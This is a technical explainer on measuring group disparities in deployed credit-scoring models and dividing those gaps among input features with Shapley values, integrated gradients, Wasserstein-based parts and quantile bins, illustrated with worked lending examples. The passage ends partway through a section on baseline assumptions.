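# Explaining group disparities in deployed machine-learning models by input feature

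## Group gaps, drift and feature attributions: the basics

Banks, employers and insurers use machine-learning models to score people from information about them, and use the scores to help decide whom to lend to, interview or insure. Such a model often gives one group lower average scores than another, and this gap can grow or shrink after the model goes into use. Feature attribution methods divide a single prediction among the model's inputs. Since about 2020, researchers have also used them to divide the gap between two groups, so that an operator can see which inputs account for it.

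Suppose a lender's model gives each loan applicant a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores for those it rates as more likely to repay. The lender approves everyone who scores at least 0.60. In March, men score 0.62 on average and women 0.60. In April, the men's average is still 0.62 but the women's has fallen to 0.54, and the risk team has to find out why. The application form may have changed so that one field now arrives empty, a marketing campaign may have brought in younger women, or an engineer may have installed a new version of the model on April 1.

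### Measuring the gap

A protected attribute is a characteristic by which an auditor groups people to check for unequal treatment, whether or not the model receives it as an input. Here it is sex. A group gap is any difference between two groups in the model's average score, approval rate or error rate. The table gives April's figures for 1,000 applicants of each sex. It also shows who would repay, which no lender knows when it decides.

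| April | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Approvals | 500 | 380 |
| Applicants who would repay | 750 | 750 |
| Approvals among them | 450 | 345 |
| Applicants who would default | 250 | 250 |
| Approvals among them | 50 | 35 |

The demographic parity difference is the gap between groups in average score or in approval rate. In April it is 0.62 − 0.54 = 0.08 for scores and 0.50 − 0.38 = 0.12 for approvals. Fairlearn, an open-source Python library for fairness checks, computes it only for yes-or-no decisions, as the highest group's approval rate minus the lowest's (*Common fairness metrics*, Fairlearn documentation).

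The adverse impact ratio is the approval rate of the protected group divided by that of the comparison group. April's ratio is 0.38 / 0.50 = 0.76, down from 0.90 in March, when the lender approved 450 women in 1,000. When approvals are rare, the ratio can be low even though the difference in approval rates is small. A lender that approves 5 percent of men and 3.8 percent of women also has a ratio of 0.76, but the difference is only 1.2 percentage points.

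The equalized odds difference compares people who have the same true outcome. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed the underlying criterion, that a model should approve the same share of each group among people who would repay (the true-positive rate) and the same share among people who would default (the false-positive rate). In April the lender approves 60 percent of the men and 46 percent of the women who would repay, a gap of 14 points. Among those who would default, it approves 20 percent of the men and 14 percent of the women, a gap of 6 points. Fairlearn's function returns the larger gap, so the equalized odds difference is 0.14.

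Any measure that uses approvals depends on where the lender puts the cut-off. *FairCanary* (Ghosh, Shanbhag and Wilson, 2022), a paper on a system for monitoring models in use, illustrates this with two hypothetical score distributions. At one cut-off, about 95 percent of each group gets the favourable prediction and demographic parity holds. At another, the shares are 60 and 90 percent. This is one reason to track scores as well as decisions.

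The lender can calculate the demographic parity difference and the adverse impact ratio right away, since both need only scores or decisions and each applicant's group. The equalized odds difference also needs true outcomes, which come later. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026), a study of credit-risk models, gives 6 and 12 months after a loan starts as examples of when lenders observe defaults, so outcome records for recent loans are incomplete.

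Refused applicants have no repayment outcome, because they never got a loan. Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, therefore treat the usual training label, whether a granted loan defaulted, as a proxy for creditworthiness. If a lender calculated the true-positive rate using only the people it approved, the rate would be 100 percent for both men and women, since everyone in the sample was approved. So an equalized odds difference for a live credit model depends partly on guesses about whether refused applicants would have repaid.

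### A gap is a measurement

Auditors often compare the adverse impact ratio with 0.8, a threshold known as the four-fifths rule. April's ratio of 0.76 is below it. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) describes the rule as the dominant legal test for adverse impact in the United States, and *Auditing Discriminatory Patterns in Mortgage Lending Through Association Rules and Fair Binning* (2026) applies it to home loans. The threshold comes from US federal employment law, and Fairlearn objects to its general use. Even in employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is only initial evidence, and someone must still show a causal link between the statistic and the alleged discrimination.

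Graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973 show how a gap between groups can mislead. Men who applied were more likely than women to get in. But according to Fairlearn, only four of 85 departments showed a bias against women, and six showed one against men. Women had tended to apply to the departments that were hardest to get into, so the overall gap was a poor guide to what individual departments were doing.

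More generally, Hardt and colleagues prove that two situations with different causes, and arguably different verdicts on fairness, can produce identical joint statistics of decision, outcome and group. No test that uses only those statistics can tell the two situations apart. A group gap alone does not establish discrimination, in the everyday or legal sense, because that depends on what produced the gap. To learn more, the analyst has to look at the inputs.

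Hardt and colleagues call removing the protected attribute, here sex, from a model's inputs "fairness through unawareness". They judge it ineffective because other features can predict the attribute. A proxy feature is an input that is statistically related to the protected attribute but is not the attribute itself. If the women who apply to the lender have on average spent fewer years in their current job, then years in the job is a proxy for sex, and the model can score women lower through that feature alone.

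Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for Fair Machine Learning*, show the effect with a model that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They retrained the model until its output no longer depended on sex. The new model matched the old one's predictions for more than 98 percent of the test cases, and the demographic parity difference fell only from 0.193 to 0.184. The attributions for marital status and relationship, both proxies for sex in these data, rose.

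Lenders already screen for proxies. Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026), in *The Fair Lending Model*, interviewed 35 people who work in or around fair-lending compliance in the United States. One lawyer described a search for inputs "highly correlated with a prohibited basis". A regulator described red, yellow and green lists. Red variables may not enter a model, yellow ones need more analysis, and green ones have a defensible connection to credit. Some such sorting is unavoidable, since correlation alone would also flag variables like income, which is related to sex and race but bears on whether a person can repay.

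### Why a gap moves

Drift is a change after deployment in the inputs, the outcomes, or the relation between them. Ghosh and colleagues distinguish data drift, in which the live inputs x come to differ from the training data, from concept drift, in which the relation between the inputs and the outcome y changes. Data drift is a change in P(x), and concept drift is a change in P(y | x).

A model that nobody has altered always gives the same application the same score. So if women's average score fell in April and the model is the same as in March, the inputs must have changed, either because different women applied or because the lender recorded the same facts differently. A change in how well people repay cannot have moved the scores, but it would show up months later in the error rates.

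A gap between groups can change even when a model's output doesn't. In *Fairness Drift*, Liu (2026) studied this in Cook County, Illinois, where the home values assessed for property tax stay in force for three years at a time. Cheap homes there had long been over-assessed relative to expensive ones. Between 2017 and 2022, prices nearly doubled in the least expensive fifth of neighbourhoods in the southern suburbs and rose by about a quarter in the most expensive fifth. Because the market was catching up with the assessments of cheap homes, the distortion shrank by nearly a fifth within one cycle, before the assessor had revised any values. The groups here are price bands, but the mechanism would work the same way for any two groups whose outcomes change at different rates. Liu notes that the credit-scoring models US mortgage lenders had to use were also fixed for a long time, dating from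 the early 2000s and staying in force until regulators approved replacements in 2022.

Even when outcomes are known, it can be hard to tell what kind of drift has occurred. Shoeibi and colleagues trained models on LendingClub loans from 2013, of which 15.6 percent defaulted, and tested them on loans from 2016, of which 23.3 percent did. The models ranked the later borrowers about as well as the earlier ones, but their predicted probabilities were inaccurate. Shifting all the probabilities by the same amount on the log-odds scale removed most of the error. That pattern fits a general rise in defaults better than a change in which features matter. But the data are not enough to identify the cause, and when the researchers introduced artificial changes in the relation between features and defaults, their checks detected only the larger ones.

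Retraining differs from drift because it changes the function itself, so two identical applications can get different scores a month apart. The two are easy to confuse because Ghosh and colleagues call retraining the primary remedy for drift, and a new model therefore often arrives just when the inputs or outcomes have been shifting. A new model may also introduce a gap. In 2023 Cook County's assessor revalued the southern suburbs with a machine-learning model trained on the boom years. Prices then stalled in the neighbourhoods that had been rising fastest, and the new values there were too high. The lender's analyst can separate retraining from drift by running April's applications through March's model. If the women's average is still 0.54, the inputs are responsible.

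### Dividing one prediction among its inputs

Once the analyst knows that the inputs changed, the next step is to find out which ones. A feature attribution is a number for how much one input contributed to one prediction. It is meaningful only relative to a baseline, which is the reference input or set of reference rows that the method compares the applicant with. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, trace the need for a baseline to how people assign blame, which is by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the cause. For an image, the natural baseline is a black picture. A loan application has no such neutral version, since an applicant with zero income and zero years of work would be very odd. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list the population average and a sample of training rows among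 the common baselines.

Suppose the lender's model is a plain weighted sum:

score = 0.34 + 0.005 × income in thousands − 0.3 × share of credit limit in use + 0.01 × years in the job

The average applicant earns 60 thousand, uses 0.4 of the credit limit and has been in the job six years, which gives a score of 0.58. One woman earns 40 thousand, uses 0.6 of the limit and has been in the job two years, which gives a score of 0.38. Each feature's attribution is its weight times the difference between her value and the average. This gives −0.10 for income, −0.06 for credit use and −0.04 for years in the job. They add up to −0.20, which is her score minus the average applicant's. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) gives this rule for linear models with independent features.

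Most models in use are not additive, so the effect of one input can depend on the values of the others. For example, credit use may count for more at low incomes. It is then not obvious how much of a prediction to attribute to each input. The Shapley value and integrated gradients are two ways to divide it among them.

The Shapley value comes from a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the features:

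$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

In the formula, φᵢ is the attribution of feature i, N is the set of all features and d is their number. S runs over every subset of features that leaves out i, and |S| is the size of the subset. The term v(S) is the model's average prediction when the features in S have the applicant's values and the rest take theirs from the baseline rows. The square bracket is the change in that average when feature i is added to S. The fraction in front is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i when all the features are added in random order. With three features, the weights are 1/3 when i comes first, 1/6 for each of the two cases where one other feature comes before it, and 1/3 when it comes last.

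v(S) can be defined in other ways. Lundberg and Lee start from the expected prediction given the known features, and get the version above by assuming that the features are independent.

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, move all the inputs from the baseline to the applicant at once, in a straight line, and add up the slope along the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha\,(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

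Here f is the model, x the applicant's inputs and x′ the baseline. The number α gives the position on the straight line from the baseline (α = 0) to the applicant (α = 1). The fraction under the integral is the gradient, which is how fast the score changes at that point if feature i alone changes slightly. The factor in front is how much feature i changes from the baseline to the applicant.

The slope at the applicant's own position is not enough. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that. Between a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the prediction rises by 1, but the slope at 2 is zero, so using that slope alone would give the input an attribution of zero. Along the path from 0 to 2, the slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so it averages ½. Multiplying this average by the change in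 input, 2, gives the correct attribution of 1.

Both methods share the property that the attributions add up to the prediction minus the baseline prediction:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} \phi_i = f(x) - \text{baseline prediction}$$

An applicant's feature attributions sum to the applicant's prediction minus a baseline prediction, a property called completeness, efficiency or local accuracy. For integrated gradients the baseline prediction is f(x′). For Shapley values it is v(∅), the prediction when no feature has the applicant's value, which is the average score over the baseline rows. The property holds for Shapley values because the changes from adding features one at a time, in any order, sum to the full prediction minus v(∅), and averaging over orders keeps that total. For integrated gradients it follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Because the property holds for each applicant, it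 also holds for group averages, so an analyst can use attributions to divide the gap between men and women into shares for each feature.

Attribution methods can divide the same total change differently among the inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of the function min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients assigns the whole change of 1 to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller input all along the path. The Shapley value assigns half to each, because the function changes only when the second input is switched from its baseline, and each input is second in half of the orderings. They concede that preferring one answer over the other is somewhat subjective.

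The baseline affects an attribution as much as the method does. Suppose the average male applicant has been in his job for ten years and otherwise matches the overall averages, which gives him a score of 0.62. The woman who scored 0.38 loses 0.08 for her two years in the job when compared with him, rather than the 0.04 she lost when compared with the average applicant.

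## Theory: how a group gap in scores is divided among features

Because attributions add up for each applicant, an analyst can get from single applicants to groups by averaging and subtracting. This route comes from SHAP's *Explaining quantitative measures of fairness*, an article in the documentation of a popular Python library for Shapley values. The analyst computes every feature's attribution for every applicant, averages the attributions within each group, and subtracts one group's average from the other's. The result for feature i is its gap share:

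$$G_i=\frac{1}{n_A}\sum_{x\in A}\phi_i(x)-\frac{1}{n_B}\sum_{x\in B}\phi_i(x)$$

Here A and B are the two groups, n_A and n_B are the numbers of people in them, and φᵢ(x) is the attribution of feature i for applicant x. Write b for the baseline prediction. Over all features, the average attributions in group A add up to A's average score minus b, and those in group B add up to B's average score minus b. The subtraction removes b:

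$$\sum_i G_i=(\bar f_A-b)-(\bar f_B-b)=\bar f_A-\bar f_B$$

The derivation requires only that attributions add up for each person, so it holds for Shapley values and integrated gradients, even when the model is nonlinear.

### A credit score with two inputs

Suppose a lender scores applicants in points:

score = 600 + 2 × income in thousands − 30 × late payments

Applicants in group A earn 60 thousand on average and have 1.0 late payments. Those in group B earn 50 thousand and have 1.5.

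| | Group A average | Group B average | Difference | Points per unit | Gap share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousands) | 60 | 50 | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| Late payments | 1.0 | 1.5 | −0.5 | −30 | 15 |
| Score | 690 | 655 | 35 | | 35 |

In a linear model, subtracting one group's average attribution from the other's cancels the baseline value and leaves the feature's weight times the difference between its group averages. Integrated gradients also give 20 for income and 15 for late payments, because the slopes, 2 for income and −30 for late payments, are constant along the path.

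Both groups need the same baseline. If the lender measured group A against A's average applicant and group B against B's, each feature's attributions would average zero in both groups, so the shares would add up to 0 instead of 35.

Shares can have opposite signs, so a small gap can be the sum of large shares that offset each other. If group B had 0.5 late payments on average, its average score would be 685 and the gap would shrink to 5. Income's share would still be 20, and the share of late payments would be −15.

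The derivation works for a difference between two averages. The adverse impact ratio is a quotient, so a lender cannot split a ratio of 0.76 among features in this way. The lender can split the difference in approval rates and report the ratio beside it.

### The same shares from a single weighted average

Begley and colleagues reach the gap share by another road. They fold the group comparison into the function that the Shapley value explains:

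$$g_a(x)=f(x)\cdot\frac{(-1)^a}{p(a)}$$

The label a is 0 for people in group A and 1 for people in group B, and p(a) is the fraction of all applicants who belong to that group. The factor (−1)ᵃ flips the sign of B's scores, so adding the two groups subtracts B's scores from A's. Dividing by p(a) corrects for group size. The analyst computes Shapley values for g instead of f for each applicant, then averages them over all applicants.

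An applicant's label stays at its true value throughout the calculation, even if sex is itself an input to the model and the calculation swaps in another row's sex. For any one applicant, (−1)ᵃ/p(a) is therefore a constant. The Shapley value is linear, so multiplying a function by a constant multiplies every attribution by the same constant. The attribution of feature i under g is the ordinary attribution φᵢ(x) times (−1)ᵃ/p(a), and the average over all applicants is

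$$p(0)\cdot\frac{\bar\phi_{i,A}}{p(0)}-p(1)\cdot\frac{\bar\phi_{i,B}}{p(1)}=\bar\phi_{i,A}-\bar\phi_{i,B}=G_i$$

where the bars mark the average attribution in each group. This is the gap share again.

Suppose 60 percent of the lender's applicants belong to group A. The average income of all applicants is then 56 thousand. With that as the baseline, income's attribution averages 2 × (60 − 56) = 8 points in group A and 2 × (50 − 56) = −12 points in group B. Under Begley and colleagues' weights, these become 8/0.6 = 13.3 and 12/0.4 = 30. Their average over all applicants is 0.6 × 13.3 + 0.4 × 30 = 20.

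Because the features' shares must add up to the gap, a developer cannot hide a gap by manipulating the explanation. Retraining a model to ignore sex can move shares from sex to marital status, as happened with the census model, but the shares still add up to whatever gap remains.

For a gap in average scores, averaging and subtracting is simpler. Begley and colleagues' version is useful because changing the weights lets it explain a different gap.

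### Gaps among people with the same outcome

To divide an equalized odds gap among features, Begley and colleagues replace p(a) with the fraction of people with true outcome y who belong to group a, and average only over people with that outcome. For a loan model, the analyst averages the attributions of applicants who repaid within each group and takes the difference, then does the same for applicants who defaulted.

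Suppose 80 percent of group A and 75 percent of group B repay. The averages below are consistent with those of the whole groups.

| Applicants | Group A: income, late payments | Group B: income, late payments | Score gap | Income's share | Late payments' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 60, 1.0 | 50, 1.5 | 35 | 20 | 15 |
| Repaid | 62, 0.8 | 54, 1.1 | 25 | 16 | 9 |
| Defaulted | 52, 1.8 | 38, 2.7 | 55 | 28 | 27 |

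Some of the overall gap exists because fewer people in group B repay. If 80 percent of them did, with the average scores of repayers and defaulters unchanged, the gap would be 31 points instead of 35.

Ghosh and colleagues object to Shapley explanations of measures that depend on true outcomes, because the calculation replaces some of an applicant's values with values from other rows but keeps the outcome the same. Someone who repaid on an income of 70 thousand might not have repaid on 20 thousand. The objection matters when the outcome is part of the quantity under study, as when an analyst divides a model's accuracy among its features. It matters much less here, because the attributions in the table are ordinary attributions of the score, and the outcome only determines whose attributions go into each average.

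The same adjustment works for what Begley and colleagues call resolving variables, characteristics that an auditor accepts as legitimate grounds for different treatment. For the Berkeley admissions, the resolving variable would be the department. The analyst would compare men and women who applied to the same department and divide the gap within that department among the features.

### From scores to approvals

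Begley and colleagues' shares add up to the gap in approval rates if the model's score is a probability and the lender approves each applicant at random with that probability, so an applicant with a score of 0.7 gets a loan seven times in ten. Lenders normally use a cut-off instead. With a cut-off of 660, an applicant who scores 661 gets the same decision as one who scores 800 and the opposite decision from one who scores 659. The gap in average scores therefore does not determine how many people in each group are approved.

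The credit example shows how far the two can diverge when people within each group differ. Suppose everyone in group A earns 60 thousand, and half have no late payments while half have two, so their scores are 720 and 660. Everyone in group B earns 50 thousand, and half have no late payments while half have three, so their scores are 700 and 610. The averages are unchanged, and so are the 35-point gap and its shares of 20 and 15. At a cut-off of 660, the lender approves all of group A and half of group B. At 680, it approves half of each group.

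Shapley values can divide the approval gap directly, since they need only the output of the function for each combination of inputs. The function is now the decision, 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. The baseline rows are all applicants, with the two groups equal in size, so the average decision at a cut-off of 660 is 0.75. Take an applicant from group B with three late payments, whom the lender refuses:

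- With this applicant's income of 50 and late payments drawn from the baseline rows, the approval rate is 0.5.
- With this applicant's three late payments and income drawn from the baseline rows, the approval rate is 0.
- With both of the applicant's values, it is 0.

Income's attribution is −0.125, the average of its effect when it comes first, 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25, and its effect when it comes second, 0 − 0 = 0. For late payments, the two effects are 0 − 0.75 and 0 − 0.5, which average −0.625. The attributions add up to −0.75, the decision minus the average decision. The table shows the result of computing attributions for everyone, averaging them by group and subtracting one group's averages from the other's. Gaps and shares are in percentage points.

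| Cut-off | Approved in A | Approved in B | Approval gap | Income's share | Late payments' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 611 to 630 | 100% | 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 631 to 640 | 100% | 50% | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 641 to 660 | 100% | 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 661 to 700 | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 701 to 720 | 50% | 0% | 50 | 50 | 0 |

With the same model and applicants, income accounts for the whole approval gap at a cut-off of 710 and none of it at 635. A lender that has to explain the approval gap at a particular cut-off should therefore divide that gap, rather than the gap in scores, among the features.

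The two are still exactly related. Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues, researchers at the US lender Discover, prove in *Wasserstein-based fairness interpretability framework for machine learning models* (2020) that the gap in average score equals the approval gap added up over all possible cut-offs. With cut-offs one point apart, each extra point of score lets an applicant clear one more, so the gap in average score is the difference in the average number of cut-offs cleared. In the table, the approval gap is 50 percentage points, or one half, at 70 cut-offs (611 to 660 and 701 to 720), which adds up to 35 points of score. The Shapley value is linear, so the relation also holds for each feature. Income's share of the approval gap is a quarter at 40 cut-offs and a half at 20, which adds up to 20 points. The share for late payments is a quarter at 40 cut-offs and a half at 10, which adds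 up to 15. A feature's gap share therefore covers every possible cut-off, including many the lender would never choose.

Miroshnikov and colleagues give a practical reason to still work with scores. Developers in finance usually do not know the cut-off while they build the model, so they assess its fairness across the whole range of scores.

Integrated gradients cannot divide an approval gap among features. The decision is 0 below the cut-off and 1 above it, so its slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it does not exist. The method would therefore return zero for every feature, even when an applicant's decision differs from the baseline's. Models made of decision trees have the same problem even without a cut-off, because their scores change in steps. Ghosh and colleagues therefore offer integrated gradients only for differentiable models.

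The scale of the output also matters. The SHAP article divides a gap in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of default, so the shares add up to that gap and not to the gap in probability. If half of one group has log-odds of 0 and half has 4, while everyone in another group has 2, the log-odds gap is zero, but the average probabilities are 0.74 and 0.88.

### When equal averages hide different distributions

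A model can treat two groups differently even when the average gap between their scores is zero. Compare group A, with scores of 660 and 720, with a new group C in which half the applicants score 600 and half score 780. Both groups average 690. The lender approves half of group C at a cut-off of either 650 or 750, but it approves all of group A at 650 and none at 750.

Miroshnikov and colleagues measure such differences with the Wasserstein distance. This is the smallest average number of points by which one would have to move the scores of one group to reproduce the distribution of the other. For scores on a line, the cheapest way to do it is to match people by rank, lowest with lowest and highest with highest:

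$$W=\int_0^1\left|Q_A(p)-Q_C(p)\right|dp$$

Q_A(p) is the score below which a fraction p of group A falls, so Q_A(0.5) is the group's median score. Groups A and C differ by 60 points at every rank, so W = 60.

The distance is then split by direction. The positive part adds up the score gaps at ranks where the comparison group scores better, and the negative part adds up the gaps at ranks where the protected group does. If C is the protected group and high scores are good, the lower half of the ranks contributes 60 × ½ = 30 to the positive part and the upper half contributes 30 to the negative part. The two parts add up to the Wasserstein distance, and the positive part minus the negative part is the gap in average score, here zero.

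The same operation applies to each feature. Instead of scores, the analyst takes the distribution of one feature's attributions in each group, matches them by rank, and calculates a positive part β⁺ and a negative part β⁻:

$$\beta_i^{+}=\int_0^1\max\bigl(Q_{i,A}(p)-Q_{i,C}(p),\,0\bigr)dp,\qquad \beta_i^{-}=\int_0^1\max\bigl(Q_{i,C}(p)-Q_{i,A}(p),\,0\bigr)dp$$

Q_{i,A}(p) is now the attribution of feature i below which a fraction p of group A falls. Miroshnikov and colleagues prove that β⁺ minus β⁻ equals the difference between the groups' average attributions, which is the gap share. β⁺ and β⁻ therefore contain information that is lost when one is subtracted from the other.

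In one constructed example, a credit-risk model has five inputs. The fourth has a positive part of 0.017 and a negative part of 0.012, so its gap share is only 0.005, although it separates the groups in both directions. The published gap shares of the five inputs add up to 0.123, but the model's average gap is given as 0.153. Exact Shapley values of the same score would add up to the average gap, so at least one of the figures must come from something else.

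Groups can fare differently even when every feature's gap share is zero. Miroshnikov and colleagues build a risk model with two independent inputs that have the same average in both groups but vary more in the protected group. Both inputs' gap shares and the model's average gap are zero. But the protected group gets more very low and very high scores, and approval rates differ at every cut-off except 0.5, the midpoint. If one input instead varies more in the protected group and the second varies more in the other group, the differences cancel and both groups have the same score distribution.

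A drawback of the positive and negative parts is that they do not generally add up over features to the parts for the whole model. Suppose one feature moves all of group A up by 20 points relative to another group and a second feature moves it down by 20, so that the two groups' scores have the same distribution. Each feature has a distance of 20, but the model's distance is 0.

To restore the sum, Miroshnikov and colleagues run the Shapley calculation on the distance itself. The value of a set of features is the Wasserstein distance between the groups when only the attributions of those features count. In the example, that value is 20 for either feature alone and 0 for both together. Each feature gets the average of 20 − 0 and 0 − 20, which is 0. The attributions now add up to the distance, but unlike the gap shares of 20 and −20, they do not show that two strong effects offset each other.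 Running the same calculation separately on the positive and negative parts of the distance does show this. The feature that favours group A adds 10 to the positive part and subtracts 10 from the negative part, and the other feature does the reverse. An analyst who wants explanations of the distance to add up therefore needs to read the signed parts as well as the total.

### Dividing the gap within score bins

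Ghosh and colleagues look at the distribution in a simpler way. They sort each group by score, cut it into equally large bins, and compare the two groups bin by bin. The quantile demographic disparity, or QDD, for bin b is

$$\mathrm{QDD}_b=\bar S_{1,b}-\bar S_{2,b}$$

where the two terms on the right are the average scores of the first and the second group's members in that bin. With ten bins, the first bin compares the lowest-scoring tenth of one group with the lowest-scoring tenth of the other. With a single bin, QDD is the gap in average score.

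Feature i's contribution to the disparity in bin b is its average attribution among the first group's members in the bin minus its average among the second group's:

$$\mathrm{QDDA}_{b,i}=\bar\phi_{i,1,b}-\bar\phi_{i,2,b}$$

The proof that these contributions add up to QDD follows the derivation of the gap share, but uses only the people in the bin. It again requires the same baseline for both groups.

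Groups A and C show what the bins add. Suppose everyone in group A earns 60 thousand, as before. In group C, the half who score 600 each earn 60 thousand and have four late payments, and the half who score 780 each earn 90 thousand and have none.

| Bin | Group A score | Group C score | QDD | Income | Late payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower half | 660 | 600 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Upper half | 720 | 780 | −60 | −60 | 0 |
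| Everyone | 690 | 690 | 0 | −30 | 30 |

The gap shares in the last row already show that the zero gap comes from two offsetting effects, and the bins show where each one occurs. Late payments lower scores in the lower half of group C, and high incomes raise scores in the upper half. If the cut-off is near 650, only the late payments affect who gets a loan.

QDD contributions always add up within a bin because Ghosh and colleagues sort people once, by score, and keep each person's attributions together. Miroshnikov and colleagues sort each feature's attributions separately, so the person with the lowest attribution for income may be in the middle for late payments. As a result, the positive and negative parts they compute do not add up over features.

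A drawback of QDD is that someone has to choose the number of bins. Differences in opposite directions cancel within a bin, as they do for groups A and C with a single bin. Ghosh and colleagues note that QDD is certain to detect every difference between the distributions only when there are as many bins as people. Each bin then compares two individuals of the same rank, and a single person's attributions can be erratic.

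They also suggest tracking two figures for a model in use. One is the largest disparity in any bin, and the other is the disparity in live data minus the disparity in the training data. A lender can calculate both for any pair of groups from one set of attributions, but the additive version of the Wasserstein explanation needs a new calculation for every pair.

### Groups first, then features

A feature's share of the gap, calculated from a few hundred applicants, may be due to chance in who applied. *Shapley meets Rawls* (Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard, 2026) divides the gap and tests for statistical significance. It deals with yes-or-no decisions and applies the Shapley value twice, first to the groups and then to the features.

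In the first stage, the players are the two groups. The value v of a set of groups is the approval rate among its members divided by the rate of a random classifier, and the value of the empty set is 0. With two groups, the Shapley formula reduces to

$$\varphi_A=\tfrac12\bigl[v(A,B)+v(A)-v(B)\bigr],\qquad \varphi_B=\tfrac12\bigl[v(A,B)+v(B)-v(A)\bigr]$$

The difference φ_A − φ_B equals v(A) − v(B), so it is zero exactly when the groups have the same approval rate. In the credit example with a cut-off of 660, the approval rates are 1.0 for group A, 0.5 for group B and 0.75 for both together. Dividing these by the random rate of 0.5 gives values of 2, 1 and 1.5, so φ_A = 1.25 and φ_B = 0.25. Their difference of 1 is the approval gap of 0.5 divided by the random rate. The same construction works for true-positive and false-positive rates, and for the share of approved applicants who repay.

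In the second stage, the players are the features, and the Shapley value divides φ_A and φ_B among them. If feature k contributes C_A to φ_A and C_B to φ_B, it contributes C_A − C_B to the gap, and these differences add up over all features to φ_A − φ_B. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues point out that, because of linearity, dividing φ_A − φ_B directly gives each feature the same share of the gap. The only difference is that dividing φ_A and φ_B separately gives two numbers per feature instead of one.

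They argue that the two numbers can guide a remedy. If income raises approvals for both men and women, but more for men, reducing its influence closes the gap by making both groups worse off. If marital status raises men's approvals and lowers women's, reducing its influence hurts men and helps women. This argument is weakened by the formula for φ_A, which contains the approval rate of group B. Suppose the groups are equally large and a feature lowers women's approval rate from 50 to 30 percent but leaves men's at 50 percent. With a random rate of 0.5, the feature's contribution is −0.3 for women and +0.1 for men, although it did not change men's approval rate. To measure a feature's effect on men's approvals, an analyst should run the calculation on men's approval rate alone.

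Another limitation is that the shares in the method of Amri-Jouidel and colleagues depend partly on models the lender doesn't use. The Shapley values described so far fill in missing features from baseline rows, whereas this method drops them and uses a classifier trained on the remaining features. With four features, that takes 15 classifiers. The shares still add up to the full model's gap, but they also depend on how the 14 other classifiers behave. The method therefore suits a developer deciding which inputs to collect better than an operator who has to explain the model in service.

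For the overall gap, the test reduces to the standard comparison of two proportions:

$$Z=\frac{\hat p_A-\hat p_B}{\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)\left(\frac{1}{n_A}+\frac{1}{n_B}\right)}}$$

Here p̂_A and p̂_B are the observed approval rates, and p̂ is the rate for both groups together. If the true rates are equal, Z lies between −1.96 and 1.96 in about 95 percent of large samples. April's approval rates of 50 percent for men and 38 percent for women, with 1,000 applicants each, give a Z of 5.4. With 100 applicants each, the same rates give a Z of 1.7, so the gap could be due to chance.

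For a single feature k, the test divides its contribution to the gap by an estimate of its standard error:

$$Z_k=\frac{C_A-C_B}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(C_A)+\mathrm{Var}(C_B)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(C_A,C_B)}}$$

The covariance is needed because both contributions use data from both groups. A feature can pass this test even if the overall gap is zero, since other features may offset it. The test assumes that applicants are independent of one another and of the training data, and it treats the trained classifiers as fixed. It therefore accounts for random variation in who applied but not in how training turned out.

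A gap share is a difference between two averages, so an analyst can test it with an ordinary two-sample test on the attributions. According to SHAP, one feature's share can often reach significance when the total gap does not, because the other features add noise to the total. Suppose late payments lower group B's average score by 10 points and income is the same in both groups. Within each group, attributions have a standard deviation of 30 points for late payments and 40 for income. If the two features are independent, scores have a standard deviation of 50. With 100 people in each group, the total gap has a standard error of 7.1 points and a Z of 1.4, while the late-payment share has a standard error of 4.2 points and a Z of 2.4.

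Testing every feature also produces false positives. If a model has 40 inputs and none contributes to a gap, on average two will still have significant shares at the 5 percent level. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues repeat each test with five ways of dividing a total, including the Shapley value, and report a feature only if at least three agree. Another of the five, the Equal Surplus value, gives each feature what it achieves alone plus an equal part of whatever remains. Requiring agreement makes the results depend less on the choice of formula, but it does little to prevent false positives because all five methods use the same applicants and classifiers.

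## Theory: the assumptions each method makes and how they fail

The shares of a gap assigned to individual features add up to the whole gap no matter which baseline the analyst picks or how the calculation fills in missing features. A correct total is therefore not evidence that the gap is divided correctly among the features. The division depends on several assumptions, and each can fail in an example small enough to check by hand.

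### The baseline

The baseline cancels out of the gap shares in a linear model, but not when the effect of one input depends on another. Suppose the score is the product of two inputs, f = x₁x₂. If everyone in group A has the values (2, 3) and everyone in group B has (1, 1), the scores are 6 and 1 and the gap is 5.

With (0, 0) as the baseline, switching x₁ from 0 to 2 for group A adds nothing to the model's output if x₂ is still 0, and adds 6 if x₂ is already 3. The Shapley value of x₁ is the average of these two changes, 3, and x₂ also gets 3. In group B, each feature gets ½, so each feature's share of the gap is 2.5.

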